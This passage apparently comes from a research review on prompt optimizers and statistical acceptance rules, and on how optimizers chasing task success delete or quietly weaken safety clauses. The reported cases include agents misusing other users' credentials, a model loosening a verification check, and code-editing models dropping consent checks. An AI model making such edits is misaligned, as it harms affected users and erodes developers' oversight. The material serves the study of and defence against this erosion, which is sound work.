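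A rough calculation supports this. From the published effect size, the standard deviation of the score change across tasks is about 0.32, which gives a standard error of 0.065 with 24 tasks. GEPA wrote six candidates in the first run. If all six were neutral, the best would appear to gain about 0.08 if their errors were independent, and less if they weren't. The average gap across the three runs is 0.106, so selection could plausibly explain most of it.

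### Checking the gain on unused items

The simplest remedy for an overstated gain is to score the first and last prompts on items that the optimizer never used. Hu and Tang calculated what this would have achieved across 151 runs with 16 selection items. The loops overstated their gains by 10.8 points on average, and their typical error (the root mean square) was 15.5 points. Scoring both prompts on 64 unused items removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This takes 128 extra responses, a tenth of the number the loop uses to score candidates.

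An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as the average true gain of 6.2 in those runs. The audit can therefore expose a reported gain of 25 points that is really 2, but it can't distinguish a gain of 2 points from a loss of 2. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

This kind of audit can also miss the removal of a safety clause, because it compares the first prompt with the last, and a real gain from another edit can hide the removal. A developer can find the removal by comparing the two texts, and can then test the last prompt with the clause restored.

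## Can a stricter acceptance test stop edits based on noise?

Acceptance rules that require statistical evidence reject nearly all the edits that scored higher only by luck. In one set of experiments, a greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 such edits per run, while a stricter rule called PACE accepted almost none. The final prompts are often no more accurate, though, because strict rules also reject real improvements. Strict rules also favour whatever safety text the prompt already contains, because they make a clause that doesn't lower the score as hard to delete as it is to add.

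### How PACE decides

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, treats each proposed edit as a series of bets. The optimizer runs the current prompt and the edited prompt on the same items and starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. It then goes through the items one by one:

1. If both prompts get the item right, or both get it wrong, the item is a tie and the wealth doesn't change.
2. On a discordant item, the rule stakes half the current wealth on the edited prompt. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
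3. If the wealth reaches 20, the optimizer accepts the edit and stops. If the items run out first, it keeps the current prompt.

An edit with no losses needs eight wins to pass, which bring the wealth to 1.5⁸, or 25.6. Seven wins bring it only to 17.1. An edit with one loss needs ten wins, and an edit with five losses needs sixteen. Hu and Tang point out that an edit always needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare with a selection set of 16 items.

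In the office-assistant example, deleting the confirmation clause would win 14 items and lose 10. The wealth after all 24 would be 1.5¹⁴ × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.29, so PACE would keep the clause unless most of the wins came early. PACE needs at least eight wins to delete a clause, which is very unlikely on 40 items with 10% discordant. It would therefore delete a clause with no effect on accuracy less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 40% for greedy acceptance.

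The threshold of 20 comes from the 5% error rate that ZayxShawn chose. If the edited prompt is no better than the current one, every bet is fair at best, so the expected wealth can't rise above 1 under any stopping rule. Suppose the wealth reaches 20 with probability p. Stopping there gives an expected wealth of at least 20p, and since this can't exceed 1, p is at most 1/20. This is a case of Ville's inequality, and the bound holds even if the optimizer checks the wealth after every item. If the optimizer instead recalculated the p-value from McNemar's test after each item and stopped at the first value below 0.05, it would get false positives more than 5% of the time.

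A stricter test is also less likely to accept small real gains. If an edit truly adds 5 points and 10% of items are discordant, PACE accepts it less than 1% of the time in a 40-item test. More items don't always help, because when half the wealth is staked on each discordant item, the wealth tends to grow only if the edit wins more than 63% of those items. An edit that gains 2 points at the same discordance rate wins 60%, so the wealth tends to shrink however long the test continues. With a fifth of the wealth staked instead, it would tend to grow, but acceptance would take roughly 1,500 items.

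### One candidate or a whole run

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. An optimizer that tests 100 useless edits could accept up to five of them on average and still stay within the limit. ZayxShawn says that the guarantee doesn't cover a whole run.

Even the limit for one candidate depends on conditions that optimizers usually break. Hu and Tang note that the limit no longer holds if the optimizer chooses the best of several edits before the test. Reusing the same items each round also invalidates it. In both cases the candidate may have reached the test because it suits those particular items, so the bets are no longer fair. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) avoids the second problem by comparing each candidate with the current version on a fresh batch of items every round. ZayxShawn objects that an optimizer rarely has a steady supply of new labelled items, and relies on experiments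 to show that reuse does little damage.

An acceptance rule can control errors over a whole run by limiting either the probability of accepting even one false edit or the share of accepted edits that are false. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared both kinds of rule with greedy acceptance and PACE on two models and three benchmarks, with 200 validation items, 30 rounds and five runs per setting. They tested two versions of a method that limits the probability of any false edit. One accepted no edits in 30 runs, and the other accepted three in total.

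The paper's own method, TRUST, limits the share of accepted edits that are mistakes. It starts with an error budget and uses part of it in each round. The amount used determines how much evidence the next edit needs. Each accepted edit makes later edits easier to accept, because one mistake is a smaller share of ten edits than of two. TRUST also requires more evidence from items that earlier rounds have used.

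On average, 46% of the edits that greedy acceptance kept failed to improve test accuracy, compared with 3% for TRUST. The formal guarantee is much weaker than that result. With the experiment's settings, it ensures only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted edits will lose 10 points or more. It also assumes that the bias from reused items stays within a limit that Gao and colleagues cannot determine from the data.

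### Experiments with PACE

ZayxShawn tested PACE on school maths problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Another model proposed one edit to the system prompt per round. The optimizer used the same 40 items throughout to select edits, and ZayxShawn measured the true effect of each edit on a separate set of 120 items.

In the first experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so the optimizer could make one large, real improvement by deleting it. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion model, greedy acceptance and PACE both gained 57 points. Greedy acceptance made 3.4 edits per run, of which 42% were false, meaning they didn't raise accuracy on the 120 items. PACE made only the one real improvement. With the 3-billion model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much between runs that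 this difference could be due to chance.

An ordinary paired test on all 40 items did exactly as well as PACE in these runs. A gain of 57 points on 40 items means about 23 more wins than losses, so almost any test would detect it. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 on average. A gain of 18 points gives about seven more wins than losses, just short of the eight that PACE needs.

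The second experiment had no planted instruction and no large improvement to find. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their answers were partly random. The table shows averages over three runs and gives changes in accuracy in points.

| Model size | Edits per run, greedy | False edits, greedy | Change in accuracy, greedy | Edits per run, PACE | Change in accuracy, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
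| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 | 0.3 | −1 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Run noise probably caused most of the greedy edits. ZayxShawn also reports that greedy acceptance kept almost no edits when the starting prompt had no planted flaw, apparently in a test where the answers weren't random. Greedy acceptance made a similar number of edits (12 to 16 per run) on a second set of maths problems and on ARC-Challenge, and PACE again made almost none.

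The evidence that greedy edits lower accuracy is weaker. The drop for the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 7 points across three runs. The 3-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy, although all its edits counted as false, so many of the false edits must have been neutral. Hu and Tang's preregistered runs showed no clear loss either.

The planted instruction is the more informative case for safety clauses, because PACE scored the prompts only on maths and would just as readily delete a protective instruction that had the same effect on accuracy. On a 40-item test, deleting a clause that lowers accuracy by 20 points and never helps would win on eight items on average, so PACE would have roughly even odds of removing it.

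### A limit on broken items

An edit can raise the average score and still break items that the current prompt gets right. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a rule that limits this damage. They tested it on agents that keep a "skill document", a file of instructions that an optimizer edits between rounds. Let w be the number of items that an edit fixes and ℓ the number that it breaks. SAGE accepts the edit only if it meets three conditions:

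- The weighted gain, w − λℓ, is positive. The weight λ is at least 1, so a broken item counts at least as much as a fixed one.
- A one-sided test is significant. The p-value is the probability of at least w wins among the w + ℓ discordant items if each were a win with probability λ/(1 + λ).
- The edit breaks no more than a set fraction of the items that the current document solves.

With λ = 1, the second condition is a one-sided McNemar's test, which an edit can pass with five straight wins (p = 0.031). With λ = 2, it needs eight (p = 0.039).

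Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with greedy acceptance using four models on five benchmarks, for 20 settings in total. They measured the regression rate, the share of solved items that an accepted edit breaks. SAGE lowered it in 19 settings and matched greedy acceptance in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, a set of advanced maths questions, the rate fell from 36.5% to zero and the final score rose from 34.2% to 48.8%. SAGE's final scores were higher in all 20 settings, by 8.7 points on average. The comparison of fixed and broken items accounted for 6.2 of those points and the significance test for the other 2.5.

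A gain in every setting is hard to explain by chance, but the size of each gain is uncertain. On four benchmarks, DeepSeek-V4's scores with greedy acceptance and with the full SAGE rule are multiples of 1/82, which would fit test sets of 82 questions. Its scores with only the comparison of fixed and broken items don't fit that pattern, so the test sets may be larger. With 82 questions, the gain would be 12 questions on LiveMath and two on SearchQA, a trivia test. The results also omit the unedited document's score and the number of edits SAGE accepted. Part of SAGE's advantage might come from leaving a good document alone while greedy acceptance damaged it.

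SAGE's guarantee has the same gap as PACE's, because SAGE reuses the validation items and controls only the error of each comparison. Its limit on broken items protects only the behavior those items measure. If they include no harmful requests, an edit can make the agent comply with such requests without breaking any item.

### Correcting the reported score

Zhang and colleagues' method, SIREN, estimates the score that a developer reports after using an acceptance rule to choose which edits to keep. Once the search ends, SIREN fixes the list of surviving prompts and splits a separate pool of items in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set the weight of each prompt and the other to measure the weighted average score. The estimate is the average over the ten splits. A bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the items at random, gives a confidence interval that accounts for the choice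 among prompts.

They tested this on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, with 11 open models and two ways of searching for prompts. Reporting the highest score on the pool overstated the reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average figures were between 0.2 points below the reference value and 0.1 above. In 67 of 176 cases, reporting the highest score also led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt, compared with 9 cases for SIREN.

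That comparison favors SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting. The weights are also nearly equal, with a prompt that scores 10 points higher getting only about 11% more weight, so the estimate is close to the average score of the surviving prompts. A developer would normally deploy the best prompt, and part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is that prompt's real advantage over the average.

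Another method in the study gives a better estimate of the bias itself. It picked the best prompt on half of the items, scored it on the other half, and averaged the scores over ten splits. These averages were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the highest scores on the pool. Reusing the items therefore seems to have inflated the scores by less than a point here, and some of that difference may arise because half the items identify the best prompt less reliably.

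### Fewer false edits, similar accuracy

The gains from SAGE contrast with Hu and Tang's finding that none of their stricter rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. A lower rate of false edits doesn't always produce a better prompt. Suppose a greedy run keeps two edits that each add 6 points and four that each lose half a point. It gains 10 points even though two thirds of its edits are false. A strict rule that keeps only one of the good edits gains 6 points with no false edits.

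Hu and Tang's runs with 64 selection items show this pattern. With the 7-billion-parameter model on question sorting, greedy acceptance kept 34 edits over eight runs and raised accuracy by an average of 19.8 points per run. Five of those edits lowered held-out accuracy, each by less than 1.8 points. McNemar's test kept eight edits, none of which lowered held-out accuracy, and the average gain was 13.6 points per run.

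A stricter test can miss many real improvements and still lose little of the overall gain. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, greedy acceptance kept about half of the edits that would have improved the agent, while PACE kept about 8%. But averaged over the six settings, greedy acceptance gained 23.6 points and PACE gained 22.4. A few large improvements probably supplied most of the gain, and many of the rejected edits may have repeated the same improvements.

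TRUST gained 24.8 points, only 1.2 more than greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang's main comparison of a stricter rule with greedy acceptance could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more, so it could have missed a difference this small, and the two studies are compatible. The size of the selection set may also matter. A strict test on 16 items can accept almost no edits, while one on 200 items can accept edits that bring real gains.

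Strict rules have a clearer advantage in stability. The largest fall in accuracy during a run averaged 5.0 points with greedy acceptance and less than 0.1 with TRUST. Developers who may stop the optimizer at any round, or who have to review each change, have good reason to prefer a strict rule even if the final scores are about the same.

### Deleting a clause and adding one

A rule that requires proof of a gain keeps the current prompt by default. If the prompt already has a safety clause that doesn't reduce performance, removing it can't produce a real gain, so the clause usually stays. In loops run by So and colleagues, a paired test preserved safeguards better than greedy acceptance.

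The same rule also stops the optimizer from adding the clause to a prompt that lacks it. A safety clause seldom raises accuracy on legitimate tasks, because it helps with harmful requests, which the selection set usually leaves out. An optimizer with a strict rule therefore tends to keep the safety clauses the developer wrote at the start and reject new ones, including those that address a newly discovered risk.

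Relaxing the rule for every edit brings back the original problem. TRUST accepts an edit once the evidence shows that it isn't more than a set tolerance (10 points in the experiments) worse than the current version. Under this rule, a tie counts slightly in favour of the edit because it is evidence against a large loss. After enough ties, the rule could accept a new clause that doesn't lower performance, but it could also accept the deletion of an old clause.

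A developer can avoid this by requiring proof of a gain to delete safety text but only a non-inferiority test to add it. The table shows how each policy would treat a clause that has no effect on performance, assuming that 10% of items are discordant, each test uses fresh items, and the non-inferiority bound is 2 points.

| Acceptance rule | Items | Chance of deleting the clause | Chance of adding the clause |
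|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| PACE | 40 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Non-inferiority test | 1,550 | 80% | 80% |
| PACE to delete, non-inferiority test to add | 1,550 | at most 5% | 80% |

The last policy needs far more items than most optimizers use. It also lets small losses add up: ten new clauses that each lower the score by just under 2 points would together lower it by almost 20. Testing each new version against the original prompt as well as the latest one would limit the total loss.

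## What happens to safety clauses when an optimizer may delete them?

An optimizer that scores only task success can lose safety clauses in two ways. If a clause barely affects success, greedy acceptance tends to delete it by chance, and a significance test prevents most of these deletions. If the clause really lowers success, its deletion can pass the significance test, and does so more reliably with more tasks. In 411 optimization runs with simulated agents, So and colleagues found both patterns. When the clause lowered success by 15 points, all six prompts stayed protected under a paired test on 20 tasks, but none did when the test used 40 tasks. The researchers planted the deletions in most runs, so those runs show how acceptance rules treat a proposed deletion, not how often optimizers propose one.

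### The two simulations

In AppWorld, an agent writes code to run errands in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Gmail, using notes that contain login details. Some tasks contain a trap: the note for the app holds another user's working login, which the task never requires. A program records harm whenever the agent acts with that login or changes the other user's account. The starting prompt has four safeguards:

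- AUTH labels each note with its owner's name.
- VERIFY tells the agent to use a noted login only if it matches the requester's own.
- PROFILE tells it to check after logging in that the account is the requester's.
- CAUTION forbids it to use anyone else's credentials.

The second environment, OpsSim, is the simulated operations service in which an agent clears stale entries. In its trap tasks, the notes suggest deleting with a wildcard (a pattern that matches many entries) or with administrator rights, either of which would also delete an entry still in use. One clause limits the agent to the ticket's scope, and another restricts its use of administrator rights. CONFIRM tells the agent to ask the owner before deleting, and DRYRUN requires a trial run before any wildcard deletion.

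In each round, the optimizer ran the old and new prompts on the same batch of tasks, normally 40, about four of which were traps. The main acceptance rules were based only on how many tasks the agent completed. In 393 of the 411 runs, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard per round, usually for eight rounds. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the prompt freely. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the main agent.

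### Masked deletion

In each environment, So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations of the four safeguards. They called a prompt "protected" if the agent caused harm in at most 5% of trap runs. The table shows some of the AppWorld results for DeepSeek.

| Safeguards in the prompt | Harm rate on trap tasks |
|---|---|
| All four | 0% |
| AUTH only | 0% |
| VERIFY only | 0.8% |
| PROFILE and CAUTION | 5.8% |
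| CAUTION only | 16.7% |
| PROFILE only | 41.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

AUTH and VERIFY are each enough on their own, so an optimizer can delete either one without causing visible harm. This is a masked deletion, in which a protected prompt stays protected because the other safeguards still block the harm. An exposing deletion leaves a previously protected prompt unprotected.

The remaining redundancy is the smallest number of deletions that would leave the prompt unprotected, which the study calls the margin. For a prompt with the set of safeguards T and harm rate h(T), it is

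m(T) = min{ |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T, h(T′) > 0.05 }.

The full AppWorld prompt has a margin of 2, because deleting AUTH and VERIFY leaves PROFILE and CAUTION, whose harm rate is just above the limit. This margin depends somewhat on the definition of harm. The audit counts PROFILE's own account check as misuse if the agent has logged in with the wrong credentials. Without that rule, PROFILE would be enough on its own and the margin would be 3.

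A batch of tasks rarely reveals a masked deletion. The new prompt causes harm at most 5% of the time, so the chance of seeing new harm in four trap tasks is at most 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. In AppWorld, masked deletions caused new harm in 1.6% of trap runs, which lowers that chance to about 6%. Exposing deletions caused new harm in 42% of trap runs.

### Deletion by noise

Because the batch contains so little information about harm, the decision depends on task success. Let g be the average gain in success from a deletion, σ the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and n the number of tasks. The expected gain in standard errors is z = g√n/σ, and the chances of acceptance are approximately

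P(greedy) ≈ Φ(z)

P(paired test) ≈ Φ(z − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. A deletion with no effect has z = 0, which gives 50% for greedy acceptance and 5% for the paired test. Greedy acceptance rejects ties, so its true rate is somewhat lower.

So and colleagues call this case "drift", a term from population genetics. All AppWorld deletions with DeepSeek fall into it, since none had an expected effect larger than 1.1 standard errors in either direction. Over six runs per rule, the greedy rule accepted 48% of proposed deletions and the paired test accepted 4%. Five of the six greedy runs ended with an unprotected prompt, compared with none of the paired runs, and four of those five had lost every safeguard. A third rule, which required a prompt to do no worse on either half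 of the batch and better on at least one, accepted 44% of deletions, and two of its six runs ended with an unprotected prompt.

To find out how much of this was luck, the researchers compared repeated runs of identical prompts. Greedy acceptance would have kept 36% of these no-op edits, close to the 40% calculated earlier for a neutral deletion. It kept 15 of 24 masked deletions, or 63%, with a rough 95% interval of 43% to 79%. The excess over 36% suggests that the deletions brought small gains within the batches. Those gains didn't carry over to new tasks, where the final greedy prompts, which had lost their safeguards, solved 35.8% and the starting prompt solved 40.0%.

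The three rules together accepted 32 masked deletions, but the 114 trap tasks in those batches showed no new harm, so they gave no warning of the deletions.

The paired test slows this process but doesn't stop it, because each round could produce another false positive. So and colleagues projected a 0.3% chance that a prompt would be unprotected after eight rounds, 19% after 64 and 77% after 200. The test also blocks useful edits, as PACE does. In simulated decisions, it accepted an edit that truly added 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for greedy acceptance. Relaxing the test's significance level from 5% to 20% raised acceptance of that edit to 54%, but also raised acceptance of masked deletions from 4% to 17%.

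### Deletion for a real gain

A significance test offers much less protection when a clause has a real cost. In OpsSim, that cost depends on the step limit. For DeepSeek, it was large with three steps and zero in calibration with four. The table shows how many of the 12 prompts for each rule became unprotected.

| Step limit | Joint cost of the clauses | Greedy acceptance | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
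| Four | 0 points | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Three | 70 points | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

In the planted-deletion runs that So and colleagues analysed this way, the paired test accepted 9 of the 292 deletions whose expected gain was below 1.645 standard errors, and 46 of the 92 whose expected gain was larger. They call acceptance in the second group "selection", because the edit survives for a real advantage.

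The deletions included CONFIRM, the most important clause. For DeepSeek, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, it was the only OpsSim clause that could protect a prompt by itself. With three steps, the paired test accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete it from the full set. All six of Sol's paired runs ended unprotected. Accepting these deletions was correct by the test's own criterion, because removing CONFIRM did raise the completion rate.

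The two paired losses at four steps have a similar explanation. In both, the test allowed CONFIRM to be deleted after a batch of 40 tasks in which the new prompt solved far more than the old one, 40 against 16 in one case and 39 against 25 in the other. Gaps that large are hard to attribute to luck. Calibration had shown no drop in tasks solved from including the clause, so the clause apparently hurt performance more in those batches than in the earlier measurements.

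To directly vary how many tasks the CONFIRM clause made the agent fail, the researchers kept the four-step limit and made the simulated owner ignore the agent's CONFIRM question on some tasks. The agent failed those tasks unless the optimizer had deleted the clause. Each cell in the table covers six runs with 40-task batches.

| Cost of CONFIRM | Unprotected, greedy | Unprotected, paired test |
|---|---|---|
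| 0 points | 5 | 0 |
| 3.3 points | 4 | 0 |
| 8.3 points | 5 | 1 |
| 15.0 points | 3 | 6 |
| 31.7 points | 5 | 4 |

Greedy acceptance lost prompts at every safety-clause cost, while the paired test began to lose them between 8 and 15 points. At 15 points, the paired test did worse than greedy acceptance, but with six runs each, that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.18). At 31.7 points, the paired test accepted all four proposals to delete CONFIRM when that clause was the last effective protection. No such proposal was made for the two prompts that survived.

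### Why a larger batch deletes cheaper clauses

The batch size determines how large a share of tasks a clause can make the agent fail before the paired test allows its deletion. Suppose a clause makes the agent fail a share c of tasks and never helps it complete one. Deleting the clause then produces a win on each affected task and no losses. A one-sided McNemar test accepts an edit after five wins without a loss, so the optimizer deletes the clause if the batch contains at least five affected tasks. If tasks are drawn independently, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a single proposal to delete the clause succeeds.

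| Clause cost | 20 tasks | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points | under 0.1% | 1% | 37% |
| 8.3 points | 2% | 24% | 98% |
| 15.0 points | 17% | 74% | nearly 100% |

The experiments also showed that, under the paired test, larger batches left fewer prompts protected. When the safety clause lowered the score by 15 points, all six prompts stayed protected with 20-task batches and none did with 40-task batches (p = 0.001). When it lowered the score by 8.3 points, the number of prompts that lost protection rose from one of six with 40-task batches to five with 120-task batches. At 3.3 points, the number rose from none to five.

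So and colleagues predicted these reversals with a simulator before running the loops. It estimated that half of the prompts would become unprotected within eight rounds at a clause cost of 20 points for 20-task batches, 9 points for 40 and 3 points for 120. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks is stronger evidence than the 120-task result, because the researchers had to fill the 120-task batches by drawing repeatedly from a pool of 60 ordinary tasks and 60 traps, and the test counted each repeat as new evidence. Counting every task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances.

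A safety clause that modestly lowers task success may remain in the prompt only because the test is too weak to detect the effect, so a larger batch makes its deletion more likely. For example, if a clause lowers success by 2 points and 10% of tasks are discordant, a paired test on 2,000 tasks would approve its deletion about 88% of the time. Two thousand tasks is roughly the sample size recommended earlier for measuring such an effect. If a clause has no effect on success, the test still accepts its deletion at most 5% of the time, even with a larger batch.

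If the score reflects how much a safety clause lowers task performance but not the harm it prevents, better measurement leads the optimizer to delete the clause sooner. Small evaluation batches would be a poor defence, because they also hide useful edits and don't protect clauses that lower the score a lot. The developer needs to include the prevented harm in the decision or stop the optimizer from editing the clause.

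### Edits that a model writes itself

The 18 free-form runs give some idea of what happens without planted deletions. When asked to make the AppWorld prompt cheaper to run, DeepSeek rarely removed a safeguard outright and more often relaxed the check inside it. One rewrite of PROFILE told the agent to verify the account only if it already doubted who owned the login. With that version as the only safeguard, the agent misused credentials in 63% of trap runs, compared with 38% for the original wording.

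Ten edits to safety text passed the acceptance rules, and So and colleagues judged that seven of them relaxed a check. On unused tasks, the ten edits raised success by an average of 7.5 points (interval 0.7 to 16.3). At least some of them therefore seem to have produced a real gain, but ten edits are too few to say much about its size.

The researchers also ran GEPA, the optimizer that rewrites prompts after analysing failures, three times on AppWorld. They scored it on task success alone and did not ask for a shorter or cheaper prompt. GEPA kept 33 of 181 valid edits. Its scores on the validation tasks rose by up to 22 points, but the final prompts solved 35 to 45% of the tasks it had not used, compared with 40% for the starting prompt. Hu and Tang's tests showed similarly overstated gains.

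All three final prompts kept the credential rules word for word, and none caused harm with DeepSeek. One was the starting prompt. In the other two, GEPA had rewritten the template for the notes so that each note included an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one of these prompts and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with 0 of 80 with the starting prompt. Seven harmful runs spread over a few tasks are thin evidence, but they suggest that a developer who checks only whether the safety clauses are still present can miss a change elsewhere that works against them.

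Using a model judge to check the edits was not much help either. The judge flagged 17 of GEPA's rewrites of the credential rules as weaker, but when the researchers read them, they found that 13 had replaced a check with a stricter rule and only two had actually weakened the rules. The judge also did not flag the template changes.

### Checking for harm

In tests by So and colleagues, acceptance rules that also counted harm only partly solved the problem. One rule rejected an edit if any trap task in the batch showed new harm. In AppWorld, it detected new harm in 14 of 18 exposing deletions but only 2 of 29 masked ones. A stricter rule tested each new prompt in 120 trap runs. It left no prompt unprotected, but five of six ended with a margin of only 1.

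In a version of OpsSim where exactly one clause blocked each kind of trap, the stricter check rejected all 23 deletions that had passed the greedy rule, and every prompt kept all its clauses. A large harm test can therefore protect a clause that is the only safeguard against a trap, but it can't measure the value of a backup clause.

That value appears only when something else changes, such as the model. The researchers gave the final AppWorld prompts to other models without further checks. Among prompts that were still protected with DeepSeek, Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 30% of trap runs with those from greedy acceptance and the other rules without a significance test, and in 0.4% with those from the paired test. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the gap was 16 percentage points.

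DeepSeek was safe with either AUTH or VERIFY, but Qwen3-30B relied mainly on AUTH. It misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when the prompt kept AUTH and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with AUTH alone, and in 89 of 200 without AUTH. In one run with the batch-level harm check, the optimizer deleted PROFILE, AUTH and CAUTION in turn without detecting new harm. The remaining prompt caused harm in 2.5% of DeepSeek's trap runs but 57.5% of Qwen3-30B's.

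The comparison is somewhat artificial, because both Qwen models solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks and few companies would switch to them for this work. With GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which could do the tasks, the gap was 2.5 points and the interval included zero. The results show that redundancy can matter when the model changes, but they give little reason to expect large harm when the new model is equally capable.

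### Two remedies and their prices

When safety text is frozen, the optimizer restores the original wording before it scores each candidate, so edits to that text have no effect. In four free-form AppWorld runs, the final prompts solved 72.5% of unused tasks, more than under any other rule in those runs, so freezing does not seem to have reduced task success there. The prompts led to misuse in 1.9% of Qwen3-30B's trap runs. However, an optimizer can still add new text that undermines the frozen text, and one of the four final prompts contained a tip that discouraged extra account checks.

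**Testing each safeguard's removal.** The optimizer removes each remaining safeguard from the proposed prompt in turn and runs each reduced prompt on 30 trap tasks. It accepts the edit only if every reduced prompt stays protected. If the tests were exact, any accepted prompt could lose one more safeguard and still be safe. In six AppWorld runs, no prompt became unprotected, and success was about the same as under greedy acceptance. Four of the six still ended with a margin of 1 because 30 tasks give only a rough estimate of the harm rate. A reduced prompt with a true harm rate of 10% would pass 18% of the time.

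The trade-offs are clearer in OpsSim with three steps, where the clauses compete directly with task success. The table covers six runs per rule, and the last two columns are averages for the final prompts on unused tasks.

| Acceptance rule | Unprotected prompts | Ordinary tasks solved | Harm on trap tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 100% | 28.8% |
| Paired test | 4 | 100% | 13.3% |
| Greedy, with CONFIRM frozen | 0 | 94.6% | 0% |
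| Greedy, with removal tests | 0 | 64.6% | 0% |

Freezing CONFIRM lowered task success by about 5 points, while the removal tests lowered it by about 35 because they forced the optimizer to keep three clauses. The researchers could freeze a single clause because they already knew it was sufficient. A developer without that knowledge would have to freeze more clauses or measure them first. The removal tests also protect the number of safeguards better than their content. The optimizer still weakened VERIFY in all three free-form runs that used the tests.

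*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes a broader approach to the same decision, proposing to accept an update only if it improves a main objective by a set amount, lowers no protected capability by more than a set amount and passes every mandatory check. A masked deletion could still pass the second condition, since harm barely changes, so a mandatory check would have to prevent it, such as a human approval that software enforces outside the prompt.

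### How far the results carry

The study covers two environments, with one kind of harm in each and four safeguards at a time. Its planted deletions put every prompt under constant pressure, which an ordinary optimizer may not do. With the free-form proposer that aimed for lower cost, 14% of candidates weakened a safeguard that was still intact, and the optimizer accepted such a change in 7.8% of rounds. Those rates come from one model and one prompt.

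Many safety clauses may also duplicate what a model already does. When So and colleagues removed the instruction to get confirmation before changing customers' records in a simulated retail service, DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. Deleting such a clause does no harm until someone replaces the model with one that behaves differently.

The researchers registered 177 predictions in advance, of which 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, seven held. Of the other seven, three found a smaller effect than predicted, two found a larger one, and two found that a rule with a harm check protected prompts less well than expected. None of these misses reversed a main claim, but they are a reason for caution about exact effect sizes. The researchers also arrived at the explanation that noise causes deletions only after an early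 prediction, that AppWorld deletions would bring real gains, failed to replicate. All the predictions about batch size held.

### Independent evidence from code

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models edit programs over 12 rounds to make them cheaper to run. The programs had to check permission before acting. These safeguards were lines of code, so the study applies to prompt clauses only by analogy. It also did not test overlapping safeguards.

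In tasks that required a user's consent, 48 of 72 programs ended up acting without it when the models repeatedly edited the current version for efficiency. One program stored the user's earlier consent and reused it after the user had withdrawn it. The change to unsafe behaviour coincided with a lower running cost in 60 of 61 cases. During the first three rounds, the acceptance tests covered only half of the relevant kinds of event, so a program could skip a necessary check and still pass.

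Running full tests from the first round onward prevented this. All 288 final programs across four kinds of task were correct and still cost 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. This supports including safety in the acceptance decision and shows that much of the available saving didn't depend on dropping a necessary check.

The study is weaker evidence that choosing cheaper programs caused the failures. When the instruction asked for clearer code instead of cheaper code, 30 of 72 consent programs were still unsafe at the end. In a smaller follow-up, neither ranking programs by cost nor changing the price of a permission check significantly changed final safety after correction for multiple tests. But the follow-up had only six starting programs per model and condition, so it could have missed a sizeable effect.

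Zhang and colleagues also found that old scores can keep an unsafe program in use. They introduced a new permission rule partway through 48 searches. In 22 of them, selection by stored scores kept returning a program that broke the new rule, although the archive already contained a correct one. Retesting the stored programs under the new rule fixed all 22 searches on the main test suite. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of agents that edit their own instructions and tools, gives the same warning about archives when safety rules become stricter. A prompt optimizer could have this problem if a developer adds a safety requirement but keeps the old scores.
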